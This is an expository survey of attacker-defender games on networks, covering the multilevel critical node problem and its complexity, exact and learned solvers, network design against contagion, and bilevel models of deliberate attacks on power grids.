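Unlike the defender in the firefighter problem, this defender can place all its protections at once, before the infection spreads further. The attacker knows the whole network. Both assumptions simplify reality, and Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2022), in *Complexity of the multilevel critical node problem*, suggest treating the model as a plan for the worst case.

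### Three moves on a path

The table gives the optimal moves for each kind of defence on a path of seven nodes, numbered 1 to 7, with a budget of one for each move.

| Defence | Vaccinate | Seed | Protect | Nodes infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | any node | – | 7 |
| Protection only | – | 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
| Vaccination only | 4 | any other node | – | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 2 or 6 | a neighbour of the seed | 2 |

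We can find these moves by working backwards. If the attacker seeds a node in an unbroken run of $m$ nodes, the defender protects the seed's neighbour on the longer side, so the infection reaches only the seed and the shorter side. The attacker's best seed is therefore in the middle, which infects half the run, rounded up. On the whole path, the attacker infects 4 nodes.

Vaccinating one node splits the path into two runs that total 6 nodes. The longer run has at least 3 nodes, so the attacker can always infect at least 2. Vaccinating node 4 limits the infection to 2 nodes. Vaccinating node 3 or 5 does the same, even though it leaves a run of 4, but either choice would be a mistake if the defender couldn't protect nodes after the attack.

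Whether the defender should act before or after the attack depends on the network. If the defender vaccinates two nodes of the path and protects none later, the attacker can still infect 2 nodes. If the defender instead protects two nodes after the attack, it can block both sides of the seed and lose only 1 node. On a star with a hub and six leaves, acting before the attack is better. Vaccinating the hub limits the damage to 1 node, but if the attacker has already seeded the hub, two protections save only two leaves and 5 nodes become infected.

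### The three-level program

For each node $v$, let $z_v$, $y_v$ and $x_v$ be 1 if the players vaccinate, seed or protect it, and 0 otherwise. Let $\alpha_v$ be 1 if the node is saved and 0 if it becomes infected. The program is

$$\max_{z}\ \min_{y}\ \max_{x,\,\alpha}\ \sum_v \alpha_v$$

subject to

$$\sum_v z_v\le k_V,\qquad \sum_v y_v\le k_A,\qquad \sum_v x_v\le k_P,$$

$$\alpha_v\le 1+z_v-y_v \ \text{ for every node } v, \qquad \alpha_v\le \alpha_u+x_v+z_v \ \text{ for every edge from } u \text{ to } v.$$

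The first line of constraints contains the three budgets. If the attacker seeds an unvaccinated node, the right-hand side of $\alpha_v\le 1+z_v-y_v$ is 0 and the node is lost. Seeding a vaccinated node has no effect, so it doesn't matter whether the rules forbid it.

The last constraint makes the infection spread. If $u$ is infected, then $\alpha_u=0$, and $\alpha_v$ must also be 0 unless the defender has vaccinated or protected $v$. The constraints don't force $\alpha_v$ to be 1 for a safe node, but the final maximization does.

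On the path, suppose the defender vaccinates node 4, the attacker seeds node 2 and the defender protects node 3. Then $\alpha_2=0$, which forces $\alpha_1=0$. Node 3 stays uninfected because $x_3=1$, and the nodes beyond it have no infected neighbour. The sum is 5.

In the weighted version, each node has its own benefit for being saved and separate costs for vaccinating, seeding and protecting it. In the directed version, infection can cross an edge in only one direction, as when one person follows another who doesn't follow back.

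### Defences that are hard to check

An NP problem asks whether there is a choice that passes a quick check. The defender's last move is an NP problem because it asks whether, given the vaccinations and the seeds, some set of protections saves at least $K$ nodes. A computer can check a proposed set by deleting its nodes and counting how many others the infection still reaches.

When protection follows the attack, the attacker wants seeds such that *every* set of protections saves fewer than $K$ nodes. Naming the seeds is no longer enough to prove that the attack works, because checking them would mean going through all the possible sets of protections. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply fails" make up the class $\Sigma_2$.

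For the whole game, the problem is to decide whether there is a vaccination such that, for every attack, some protection saves at least $K$ nodes. These three alternating quantifiers put the problem in the class $\Sigma_3$. A mate-in-two chess problem has the same form, since White needs a first move such that, for every reply by Black, some second move gives mate.

These classes are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which NP is $\Sigma_1$ and each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Most computer scientists believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below, although nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, every level would equal P. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

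### Which parts of the game are hard

Nabli and colleagues classified the game and its parts. In their results for general graphs below, "unit" means that all costs and benefits are 1.

| Problem | Undirected, unit | Undirected, weighted | Directed, unit | Directed, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect, given the seeds | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack, with no protection to follow | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
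| Attack, then protect | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2$-complete | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2$-complete |
| Vaccinate, then attack | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2$-complete | $\Sigma_2$-complete | $\Sigma_2$-complete |
| Whole game | NP-hard | $\Sigma_3$-complete | $\Sigma_2$-hard | $\Sigma_3$-complete |

The results for the two unit entries in the last row were weaker than the form of the question suggests. *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) closed this gap by proving that the game is $\Sigma_3$-complete even with unit weights.

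The row for vaccination followed by an attack describes a defender who acts only in advance, like the platform in the previous section. Spread is certain, so one seed infects everything connected to it. On an undirected network with unit weights, the attacker therefore puts one seed in each of the largest connected pieces. This reply is easy to compute, so a computer can check a proposed vaccination quickly, which makes the defender's problem no worse than NP.

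This shortcut fails when the network has weights or directed edges. If seeds have different costs and pieces have different values, the attacker must choose which pieces to seed within its budget, which is the NP-complete knapsack problem. If edges are directed, different seeds can reach overlapping sets of accounts, as in the Set Cover example in the first section. Blocking accounts on a directed network is $\Sigma_2$-complete when spread is certain. It is at least as hard when spread is random, because certain spread is a special case.

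Nabli and colleagues warn that a game can be easier to solve than its hardest part. If the defender could vaccinate every node, the best defence would be obvious, however hard the attacker's problem is in general.

### A packing puzzle inside a star

The $\Sigma_2$ results come from a packing game. One player removes an item, and the other then packs some of the remaining items, aiming for the largest total that does not exceed a limit. The first player wants to keep that total low. If the items have sizes 3, 5 and 6 and the limit is 8, removing the 6 lets the packer reach exactly 8 with the other two, while removing the 3 or the 5 holds the packer to 6. Other researchers had already proved that the general form of this game, with any number of items and a cost for removing each one, is $\Sigma_2$-complete.

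Nabli and colleagues turn the packing game into an attack on a star. The star has one leaf for each item, and the leaves are worth 3, 5 and 6. The defender has a protection budget of 8, and protecting a leaf uses as much of it as the leaf is worth. The hub is worth 15, more than all the leaves together, and takes 1 unit of budget to seed or protect. The attacker has a budget of 2, and seeding any leaf uses 1.

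The attacker has to seed the hub, because otherwise the defender protects it and saves at least 15. Once the hub is infected, the defender saves only the leaves it protects. The attacker's other seed removes one leaf, and the defender chooses which of the remaining leaves to protect within its budget of 8. The best attack therefore seeds the hub and either the leaf worth 3 or the one worth 5, for the same reason as in the packing game. The same construction works for any list of items, so a fast method for finding the best attack on a weighted star would also solve every such packing game quickly.

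A star is a tree, so weights make the attacker's problem hard even on very simple networks. The whole weighted game is also $\Sigma_3$-complete on trees. With unit weights, trees are much easier, at least for the final move. If there is a single seed, the defender only needs to protect the seed's neighbours with the largest branches behind them. The firefighter problem is NP-hard on trees because the defender protects nodes over successive turns, whereas here the defender protects them all at once.

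The problem is harder with several seeds, because saving a stretch between two of them takes a protection at each end. Nabli and colleagues handle this by working upwards from the leaves of the tree. For each branch, they record the most nodes the defender can save with a given number of protections. They also record whether an infection reaches the top of the branch and how many undecided nodes are connected to it. Combining these records takes time of order $n^5$ on a tree of $n$ nodes.

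### What the refutation of October 2026 changed

A completeness result places a problem in a complexity class but does not give its running time. A brute-force search of the whole game evaluates at most $4^n$ cases, since each of the $n$ nodes is vaccinated, seeded, protected or left alone. Complexity theorists usually assume the exponential time hypothesis to argue that no algorithm could do much better.

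Nabli and colleagues' proof for attacks on directed networks shows how such an argument would go. It translates a 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network of roughly $n(n+m)$ nodes. In the hard puzzles, $m$ is proportional to $n$, so the network has on the order of $n^2$ nodes. If 3-SAT needed time exponential in $n$, the attacker's problem on $N$ nodes would need time exponential in about $\sqrt{N}$.

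*The Exponential Time Refutation* by Fortnow describes how the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. This bound and others derived in the same way have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, but they need new proofs.

The completeness results hold however fast 3-SAT can be solved, because they rest on polynomial-time reductions between problems. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not by itself solve the three-move game, because it finds one assignment that satisfies a formula, while the defender needs a vaccination that holds up against every attack.

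### Exact solvers

With 100 nodes and a budget of three for each move, there are about $3\times10^{15}$ combinations of moves. Baggio and colleagues avoid checking most of them by using column-and-constraint generation, an extension of the constraint generation that Jia and colleagues used for blocking accounts. As before, the computer adds one attack to its list in each round and stops when the lower and upper bounds on the damage meet.

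The defender now responds to whatever attack occurs, so each attack on the list needs its own copy of the protection variables $x$ and $\alpha$. These copies are the "columns" in the method's name.

The seven-node path takes three rounds if the list starts with an attack on node 4.

| Round | Seeds on the list | Best vaccination | Lower bound | Attacker's reply | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
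| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 6 | 4 | 2 | not needed | 2 |

In the second round, vaccinating node 3 limits each of the two listed attacks to 1 infected node, but seeding node 6 then infects 2 nodes. In the third round, every vaccination choice lets at least one of the three attacks infect 2 or more nodes, so the upper and lower bounds are equal and the method stops. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) uses the same procedure for hospitals.

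Finding the attacker's reply takes the most computation because it requires solving the attack-then-protect problem in every round. *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) explains that the original method approximates this reply using linear programming duality. Duality can merge the attack and protection moves into one problem if the defender may use fractional protections. However, these can save more nodes than whole protections, so the merged problem may underestimate an attack's damage.

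Nabli and colleagues put the practical limit for exact methods of this type at around a hundred nodes, with an attacker who usually has fewer than five seeds. *A Search-Based Algorithm for Multistage Robust Discrete Linear Optimization and its Implementation* (Hartisch and Lorenz, 2026) compared three general approaches, giving each 30 minutes per problem. Hartisch and Lorenz's own solver, Yasol, searches the tree of possible moves much as a chess program does. If it has already found a vaccination that limits the damage to 2 nodes, it can stop examining another as soon as it finds an attack that infects 3 whatever the defender does next. EQuIPS, the solver from the 2025 paper, instead writes out more and more of the opponent's possible moves.

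| Test set | Problems | Column-and-constraint generation | EQuIPS | Yasol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 600 | 460 | 536 | 600 |
| Random graphs | 1,560 | 1,292 | 1,292 | 1,354 |
| Public graphs | 137 | 120 | 111 | 105 |

Yasol solved every tree in under 5 minutes but did worst on the public graphs. Its results also depended on how the rules were written. When Hartisch and Lorenz explicitly forbade attacks on vaccinated nodes instead of making such attacks useless, Yasol solved 1,397 of the random graphs but only 536 of the trees.

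The comparison is somewhat unfair to column-and-constraint generation. Hartisch and Lorenz used Baggio and colleagues' basic version rather than their more specialized ones, and the old code had to run with an older version of the commercial optimizer CPLEX.

### Learning from the last move backwards

A natural heuristic is to solve the two halves of the game separately. The defender first chooses vaccinations as if no protection would follow, then solves the rest of the game exactly. This can waste vaccinations on places that would be easy to protect later.

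Suppose a network consists of a path of 9 nodes and a separate star with a hub and 7 leaves. The defender vaccinates one node, the attacker seeds one, and the defender then protects one. A defender who ignores the last move vaccinates a node on the path, because the path is the larger piece. The attacker then seeds the hub of the star, and the defender can save only one leaf, so 7 nodes become infected. The defender should have vaccinated the hub. The attacker's best reply would then have been to seed the middle of the path, and protecting a node next to the seed would have limited the infection to 5 nodes.

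In *Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems*, Nabli and Carvalho (2020) trained a neural network to estimate how many nodes the defender will save from any position in the game. They split each move into single-node choices, so a game with a budget of three for each move has nine steps. Training starts with positions where only one protection is left. A computer can try every node in these positions and find the exact result, and the network learns from these examples. With two choices left, the computer again tries every node but uses the trained network to estimate the result from each new position. The process continues back to the first vaccination.

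The neural network has to train on positions from the middle of the game, and nobody knows in advance which ones optimal players would reach. Nabli and Carvalho generate them by random play, which can reach every position that optimal play can. They also save a copy of the neural network after each stage, so that what was learned about the later moves is not lost.

They trained it on random graphs of 20 to 60 nodes and tested it on Baggio and colleagues' problems, with at most three units per budget. The gap in the next table is the average difference between the number of nodes saved in the heuristic's game and the optimal number, as a percentage of the optimal number.

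| Nodes | Exact method: time | Separate halves: time | Separate halves: gap | Neural network: time | Neural network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 s | 6 s | 0.3% | 0.4 s | 0.5% |
| 40 | 241 s | 13 s | 7.6% | 0.9 s | 5.0% |
| 60 | 405 s | 38 s | 7.3% | 1.5 s | 4.4% |
| 80 | 636 s | 60 s | 3.8% | 2.8 s | 2.7% |
| 100 | 848 s | 207 s | 2.7% | 8.7 s | 49.6% |

On graphs of up to 80 nodes, the neural network comes close to the optimum and is far faster than either alternative. A small gap can still matter because it is measured as a share of the nodes saved. If the best defence saves 90 of 100 nodes, one that saves 2.7% fewer leaves about 12 nodes infected instead of 10.

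At 100 nodes the gap rises to 49.6%. Nabli and Carvalho trace most of this to one of the 85 problems, without which the average would be 17.8%. These two averages imply a gap of about 2,700% on that one problem. A defence that saved nothing would have a gap of only 100%, so the number of nodes saved must have been about 28 times the optimal number. No defence can do that against a competent attacker, so the neural network, which also chose the attacker's moves, evidently failed to find a devastating attack.

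Even on a small network, a weak simulated attacker can make a poor defence look good. Suppose the defender vaccinates node 2 on the seven-node path and the simulated attacker seeds node 3. The defender then protects node 4 and loses only 1 node, fewer than the 2 lost under optimal play. But an attacker who seeds node 5 infects 3 nodes. A weak simulated protector causes the opposite error and makes a good vaccination look bad. As Nabli and Carvalho point out, we know the value of a first move only if we solve all the later moves optimally. A fast heuristic can therefore propose a vaccination, but finding out how good it is requires an exact solver for the remaining two moves.

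## Choosing the network as well as its defences

The defenders so far have had to protect a network that already existed. A company setting up a computer system can also choose which machines to connect. More connections make the system more useful but also give an attacker more routes through it. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, study a designer who has to balance the two. They find that in many circumstances the best network is a star with all of the defence at its hub.

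### Fighting for each node

The designer moves first, choosing how to link $n$ nodes and how to divide $d$ units of defence among them. The adversary sees both choices, places $a$ units of attack on nodes, and then steers the successful units through the network. The game is zero-sum, and the designer tries to maximise the value of the surviving network.

A component is a connected piece of the network, and a component of $x$ nodes is worth $f(x)$. The function $f$ is convex, meaning each extra node adds more value than the one before, so one large component is worth more than two halves. *Conflict and Networks*, a survey of this research (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015), gives two examples. With $f(x)=x^2$, every node benefits from every node it can reach. With $f(x)=2^x-1$, the value is the number of different groups of nodes that could work together.

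If $a_i$ units of attack meet $d_i$ units of defence at a node, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\frac{a_i^{\gamma}}{a_i^{\gamma}+d_i^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma>0.$$

Economists call this a Tullock contest. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how much a larger force improves the chance of winning. Two units beat one with probability 2/3 if $\gamma=1$ and 4/5 if $\gamma=2$. The loser's units disappear and the winner keeps all of its own, so an attack that keeps winning does not weaken as it spreads.

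An undefended node falls to any attack, and the attackers take every other undefended node they can reach without passing through a defended one. The adversary then sends them against a defended node, where the two sides fight until one has no units left. A defended node can therefore fall and pass the attack on, unlike the protected nodes of earlier sections.

### Why the star wins

Suppose there are 12 nodes, each side has 4 units, and $f(x)=x^2$. In a star with all 4 units of defence at the hub, the adversary does best to capture four leaves with one unit each, then send all 4 units against the hub. The hub survives with probability 1/2, leaving 8 connected nodes worth 64. If the hub falls, the remaining leaves fall too, so the star is worth 32 on average. Attacking the hub directly would be worse for the adversary, because a failed attack would leave all 12 nodes standing.

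Suppose the designer builds two linked hubs, each with five leaves and two units of defence. The adversary captures two leaves of each hub and sends two units against each hub. If only one hub falls, the two units that captured it go on to attack the other.

| Outcome | Probability | Nodes left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hubs survive | 1/4 | 8 | 64 |
| One hub falls and the other survives a second attack | 1/4 | 4 | 16 |
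| Both hubs fall, together or one after the other | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The average is only 20. Even without the second attack it would have been 24, because half the time one hub would have survived with 4 nodes worth 16. An average of 4 nodes would then have survived, the same as for the star. The star is still worth more because, when value is convex, a 50% chance of keeping 8 connected nodes is better than a certainty of keeping 4.

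The same argument works for other budgets and any $\gamma$, since the odds in a contest depend only on the ratio of attack to defence. An adversary with $a$ units, facing a designer with $d$, can send $a/d$ units against each unit of defence at every hub. Each hub then faces the same odds as the hub of the star, so the designer gains nothing by splitting the defence. The argument requires $a/d$ to be a whole number, because units cannot be divided.

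Goyal and Vigier extend the argument to all connected networks when $n$ is large enough. Dziubiński and colleagues explain that the strength of the result depends on how much one node matters in a large network. If $f(n-1)/f(n)$ tends to a number below 1, as it does for $2^n-1$, the protected star is the only optimal network. If the ratio tends to 1, as it does for $n^2$, the star comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum once $n$ is large enough.

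Earlier researchers had warned that hub-and-spoke networks are fragile, because an attacker can cripple them by removing a few hubs. In this model, the hub also lets the defender protect the network with few resources.

### When several hubs or separate groups do better

Goyal and Vigier also find that several hubs or separate components can be optimal, depending on the contest, the value function and the budgets. Suppose the adversary has only 1 unit and the designer has 2, with 12 nodes, $f(x)=x^2$ and $\gamma=1$. In the star, the adversary captures one leaf and then attacks the hub, which survives with probability 2/3, so the star is worth about 81. Two hubs with one unit each are worth 69.5.

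If $\gamma=0.25$, however, the second unit at the hub raises the chance of survival from 50% to only 54%, and the star is worth about 66. The two-hub network is still worth 69.5, because each fight is one unit against one. It now does better than the star because the adversary has to win two fights in a row to destroy everything.

Separate groups can be better when the designer is badly outnumbered and numbers are decisive. Suppose there are 80 nodes, with 4 units of attack against 1 of defence and $\gamma=2$. The hub of a protected star survives with probability 1/17, so the star is worth about 340. If the designer instead makes eight separate groups of ten and uses no defence, the adversary destroys four of them and the other four are worth 400. The main result covers only connected networks, so this example doesn't contradict it. The comparison also depends on the value function. With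 $f(x)=2^x-1$, the star is worth far more than the groups despite its poor odds.

A designer with no defence should always consider splitting the network. With 12 nodes and $f(x)=x^2$, the best choice is two groups of six against one attacker and four groups of three against two.

A single hub is also risky if it might be malicious. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) assumes that the adversary knows which nodes are malicious but the designer does not. Protecting a malicious node may not stop the infection there. The best network is then either a set of equal, unprotected groups or a core of several protected nodes surrounded by unprotected ones.

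### When the attack does not spread

Splitting the network makes sense only because links carry the attack. Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) study an adversary who can remove up to $k$ nodes but whose attack does not spread. If the designer only wants the remaining nodes to stay connected, it can add spare links instead of defending nodes. This takes $\lceil n(k+1)/2\rceil$ links in total. With 12 nodes and three removals, that is 24 links, compared with 11 for a star. Protecting the star's hub is therefore cheaper if it costs less than 13 links.

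Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, also leaves out the cascade, but gives the nodes unequal values. Each node's value, $v_i$, is its number of neighbours, and each link costs the defender $c$. After seeing the network, the attacker picks one node to attack at the same time as the defender chooses $\delta$ nodes to protect. If the attacked node is unprotected, the defender loses only that node's value.

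The defender randomizes so that every node worth attacking offers the attacker the same average gain, $L$. Node $i$ must then be unprotected with probability $L/v_i$. If the attacker chooses among the $k$ most valuable nodes, these probabilities add up to $k-\delta$, which gives the defender's expected loss and payoff:

$$L=\frac{k-\delta}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/v_i}, \qquad U=\Big(1-\frac{c}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i-L.$$

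On a star with five nodes and one protection, the defender protects the hub 76% of the time and loses 0.94 on average. Stupak proves that the star has the lowest possible expected loss of any connected network, and that the complete network, in which every node is linked to every other, has the highest possible. But the star also has the fewest links, so it starts with the least value.

The next table compares these two networks with a "maxi-core" network, a type that Stupak identified. In this example, it has two nodes linked to all the others and three nodes with two neighbours each.

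| Five-node network | Links | Expected loss | Payoff at $c=1$ | Payoff at $c=1.62$ | Payoff at $c=1.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 0.94 | 3.06 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Maxi-core | 7 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Complete | 10 | 3.20 | 6.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Each link adds 2 to the total value of the nodes, so no link is worth adding for that value alone if its cost $c$ exceeds 2. The complete network is best when $c$ is below 1.6, the maxi-core network is best between 1.6 and about 1.65, and the star is best only above about 1.65, or 82% of what a link adds. With 19 nodes, the complete network is best for any cost up to about 1.895. Stupak solved a simplified version of the problem for one protection and checked the answers numerically for up to 20 nodes, although the database of networks was complete only up to 10 nodes.

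Stupak presents this as a contrast with Goyal and Vigier's result, but the two models differ in whether attacks spread as well as in node values. The complete network does well in Stupak's model largely because the damage stops at the first node. With 19 nodes, the attacker can destroy at most 18 of the 342 units of node value. If attacks could spread, capturing one undefended node would give the attacker all the other undefended nodes. Stupak also considers attacks that do harm beyond the loss of the node, for example to a firm's reputation. Giving this harm more weight makes sparser networks the best choice over a wider range of link costs.

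Whether a hub is easy to defend also depends on what the defender needs to keep. In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (2023), a link is secure only if the defender wins the contests at both ends. On a six-node star where each side has 6 units, an attacker who puts all 6 on the hub takes the whole network, because the defender cannot match them there and also hold the leaves. But if both sides can randomize and need to stay within budget only on average, each side does equally well on a star, a ring and a line.

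### Separators and transversals

Railways and airports are expensive to move, so their defenders usually have to take the network as given. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) studies this case, again without a cascade. The defender pays $c_D$ for each node it protects. The adversary then pays $c_A$ for each node it attacks, and removes the unprotected ones. Value is again convex in the size of each component, so breaking up the network is especially damaging.

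A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into more components. It is essential if no smaller set within it would produce as many components. Protecting one node of a separator blocks it, because the adversary can no longer remove the whole set. A transversal is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every separator on a given list.

The network from the section on misinformation has two groups joined by a bridge, which is a separator on its own. The two members of each group who know the bridge also form a separator, since removing both cuts off the rest of their group. The smallest transversal therefore has three nodes: the bridge and one of its contacts in each group. If the defender protects these, no attack can disconnect the network. The defender here wants to keep the groups connected, whereas in the earlier model removing the bridge helped the defender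 by stopping the cascade.

Dziubiński and Goyal prove that the best defence either protects every node or is a smallest possible transversal of the separators it blocks. It need not block every separator, because some may be too costly for the adversary to attack or for the defender to protect. The nodes it protects are often not the most central by the usual measures. The defender may even do best to leave a key node exposed and protect a larger set of other nodes, which Dziubiński and Goyal call a "queen sacrifice".

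More defence is not always the best response to cheaper attacks. The next table shows the best moves on a star with a hub and three leaves when $f(x)=x^2$ and protecting a node costs 3.5.

| Cost of attacking a node | Defender protects | Adversary removes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 13 | nothing | nothing | 16 |
| 7 to 13 | the hub | nothing | 12.5 |
| 5 to 7 | the hub | one leaf | 5.5 |
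| 1 to 5 | nothing | the hub | 3 |
| Below 1 | all four nodes | nothing | 2 |

Removing the hub reduces the network's value from 16 to 3, so the adversary won't attack it if an attack costs more than 13. Below 13, the hub needs protection. Once attacks cost less than 5, the adversary would remove at least two leaves if the hub were protected. Protecting the hub would then save too little to justify its price, so the defender leaves it unprotected. When attacks cost less than 1, the adversary would destroy even isolated nodes, and full protection becomes worthwhile.

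### Leaving defence to the nodes

Each airport or computer owner often decides on its own security. In the two-group network, either of the bridge's two contacts in a group could block their separator, so each would prefer the other to pay. Neither has much reason to pay if nobody protects the bridge. Dziubiński and Goyal show that individual choices can lead to too much or too little protection, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the result can be than under central planning.

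Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal's *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design* returns to a model with a cascade and lets a designer choose the links before the nodes decide whether to protect themselves. The adversary infects one node, and the infection spreads through all the unprotected nodes it can reach. Protection always works. Each surviving node receives an equal share of its component's value. If a component of $x$ nodes has value $f(x)=x^2$, each node's share is $x$.

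In a star with six nodes where protection costs 10, the best plan protects only the hub. The adversary then removes one leaf, leaving a network worth 25, or 15 after paying for protection. But the hub would receive only 5 for paying 10, so it does not protect itself and the attack destroys the whole network.

If protection costs 4, the opposite problem can arise. Protecting only the hub would give a total of 21. But suppose the nodes can predict which leaf the adversary would attack. That leaf would rather pay 4 and receive 5 than lose everything, so it protects itself and diverts the attack to another leaf. The other leaves do the same until every node has paid, and the total is only 12.

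Cerdeiro and colleagues show that a designer can limit these losses by choosing a different network. To prevent overprotection, it has to disconnect the network and accept that some nodes will be lost. When nodes protect themselves only if enough others do, it can create a critical node that gains from protection even if nobody else has it, which then gives others a reason to follow. (A later section compares these incentives under random and deliberate attacks.)

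### Capturing nodes one after another

Goyal and Vigier's adversary directs its attack, but fights each contest with whatever units it has left. In *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018) model an attacker for whom each success makes the next one easier. Their examples are a firm that poaches a rival's customers and an extremist group that recruits through its members' friends. People are easier to win over if many of their friends have already joined.

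The defender first distributes a fixed amount of security among the nodes. The attacker sees the result and chooses an order in which to capture nodes, one at a time, until the defender discovers the attack at time $T$. If node $v$ has $d(v)$ neighbours and security $\phi(v)$, capturing it takes time

$$\tau(v)=\frac{d(v)+\phi(v)}{\text{number of captured neighbours of } v}.$$

The attacker wants to capture as many nodes as possible before time runs out. The first node takes time $d(v)+\phi(v)$, and every later node must have at least one captured neighbour. A node with two neighbours and 2 units of security takes 4 units of time if the attacker holds one neighbour, and 2 if the attacker holds both.

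Capturing a well-connected node is sometimes better than capturing the quickest one, because although it may take longer, it makes all the node's neighbours easier to capture. Waniek and colleagues prove that finding the best order is NP-complete on general networks.

They give efficient methods for both players on cliques, stars and trees. In a clique, where all nodes are neighbours, the number of captured neighbours grows by one with each capture after the second. The attacker should therefore take the least secure nodes first and the most secure last, when it has the most help.

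On a star, the attacker can take at most one leaf before it needs the hub, so it has little choice of order. Suppose the star has six leaves, the defender has 6 units of security and the time limit is 12. If each leaf gets one unit, the attacker captures the hub in 6 units of time and then three leaves in 2 units each, for a total of 4 nodes. If the hub gets all 6 units of security, capturing it takes the full 12 units of time, and the attacker gets only 1 node. Security at the hub delays every capture that depends on it, whereas the attacker can avoid a well-protected leaf.

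For general networks, Waniek and colleagues compared rules of thumb for the attacker and the defender. Studies of attacks that spread at random had found that the defender should make all targets equally secure. Equal security was not particularly effective against an attacker who chooses the order of attack, and defences based on centrality did better in most cases.

Centrality measures based on the Shapley value, which is a node's average contribution when nodes join a group in random order, tended to perform best. One version counts the nodes that are in the group or next to it. A node scores lower if its neighbours have many other neighbours, because the group is likely to have reached those neighbours already. The tests used heuristic attacks, so a stronger attacker might change how the measures rank.

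## Deliberate attacks on power grids and the blackouts that follow

A blackout can spread between distant power lines, unlike an infection, which passes from a node to its neighbours. When a line fails, its load moves to other lines at once, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of kilometres away. Anyone who attacks or defends a grid therefore has to work out where the power will flow after a failure.

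*Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004) gives a version of the standard model of this contest, which leaves out cascading failures. The attacker moves first and disables components within a budget. The grid's operator sees the damage and adjusts the generators to minimize unserved demand. The aim is to find the components that most need protection.

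### Where the power goes

The nodes of a grid, called buses, are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Power divides among all the available routes, so an operator cannot send it along a chosen one. More of it flows through lines with low reactance, which is a line's opposition to alternating current.

Most interdiction models describe this with a linear approximation called DC power flow (the grid itself still uses alternating current). Each bus $i$ has a phase angle $\theta_i$, which measures how far its voltage is shifted relative to a reference bus. The flow from bus $i$ to bus $j$ is

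$$f_{ij}=b_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 divided by the line's reactance. Lines with equal reactance between the same two buses therefore carry equal flows. The approximation ignores some electrical losses, which Salmeron and colleagues consider acceptable for coarse, long-term planning.

Every line also has a thermal limit, the most power it can safely carry. If adjusting the generators' output cannot keep every line within its limit, the operator has to disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. Suppose a town draws 90 MW through three equal parallel lines, each carrying 30 MW and limited to 40 MW. If an attacker disables one, the other two can carry only 80 MW together, so the operator sheds 10 MW.

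For an attacker who can disable $k$ lines, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the attacker disables the line between $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. At bus $i$, let $d_i$ be the demand, $g_i$ the power generated and $s_i$ the load shed. The bilevel program is

$$\max_{\sum x_{ij}=k}\ \min_{g,s,f,\theta}\ \sum_i s_i$$

subject to

$$g_i-d_i+s_i=\sum_j f_{ij},\qquad f_{ij}=b_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)(1-x_{ij}),$$

$$|f_{ij}|\le t_{ij}(1-x_{ij}),\qquad 0\le g_i\le \bar g_i,\qquad 0\le s_i\le d_i.$$

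The first constraint balances the power at each bus, counting flows into it as negative. The next two apply the flow law and the thermal limit $t_{ij}$ to each line, and set the flow on a disabled line to zero. The last two limit each generator to its maximum output $\bar g_i$ and the load shed at each bus to the load there. The original model also includes generation costs and attacks on transformers, buses and substations, but its penalty for unserved demand is so high that load shedding dominates the result.

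### Finding the worst attack

Once the attack is fixed, the operator's problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of possible attacks, since there are about $2.6\times10^{16}$ ways to choose five lines from 5,000.

One way round this is to replace the inner problem with its dual, as in Jia and colleagues' method for blocking accounts. This turns the operator's minimization into a maximization that a solver can combine with the attacker's. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) report in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* that solving the combined program took up to three minutes on a grid of 48 buses. For a grid with a few thousand buses, just writing out the program required too much memory.

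Their alternative is decomposition, which keeps the two problems apart and alternates between them. The computer tries an attack $\hat x$, solves the operator's problem, and records the load shed $\eta(\hat x)$ and the flow on every surviving line. It then assumes that disabling another line can cost at most the power that line was carrying. For line attacks, this gives an upper bound on the damage from any other attack $x$:

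$$\eta(x)\ \le\ \eta(\hat x)+\sum_{(i,j)}|f_{ij}(\hat x)|\,x_{ij}.$$

Each such inequality is called a cut. The computer next tries the attack with the highest damage bound under all the cuts so far, and it stops when the highest remaining bound is close to the worst damage it has found. In the town example, the cut from the undamaged grid gives an upper bound of 30 MW on the damage from losing one line. The actual damage is 10 MW, so the bound is correct but loose.

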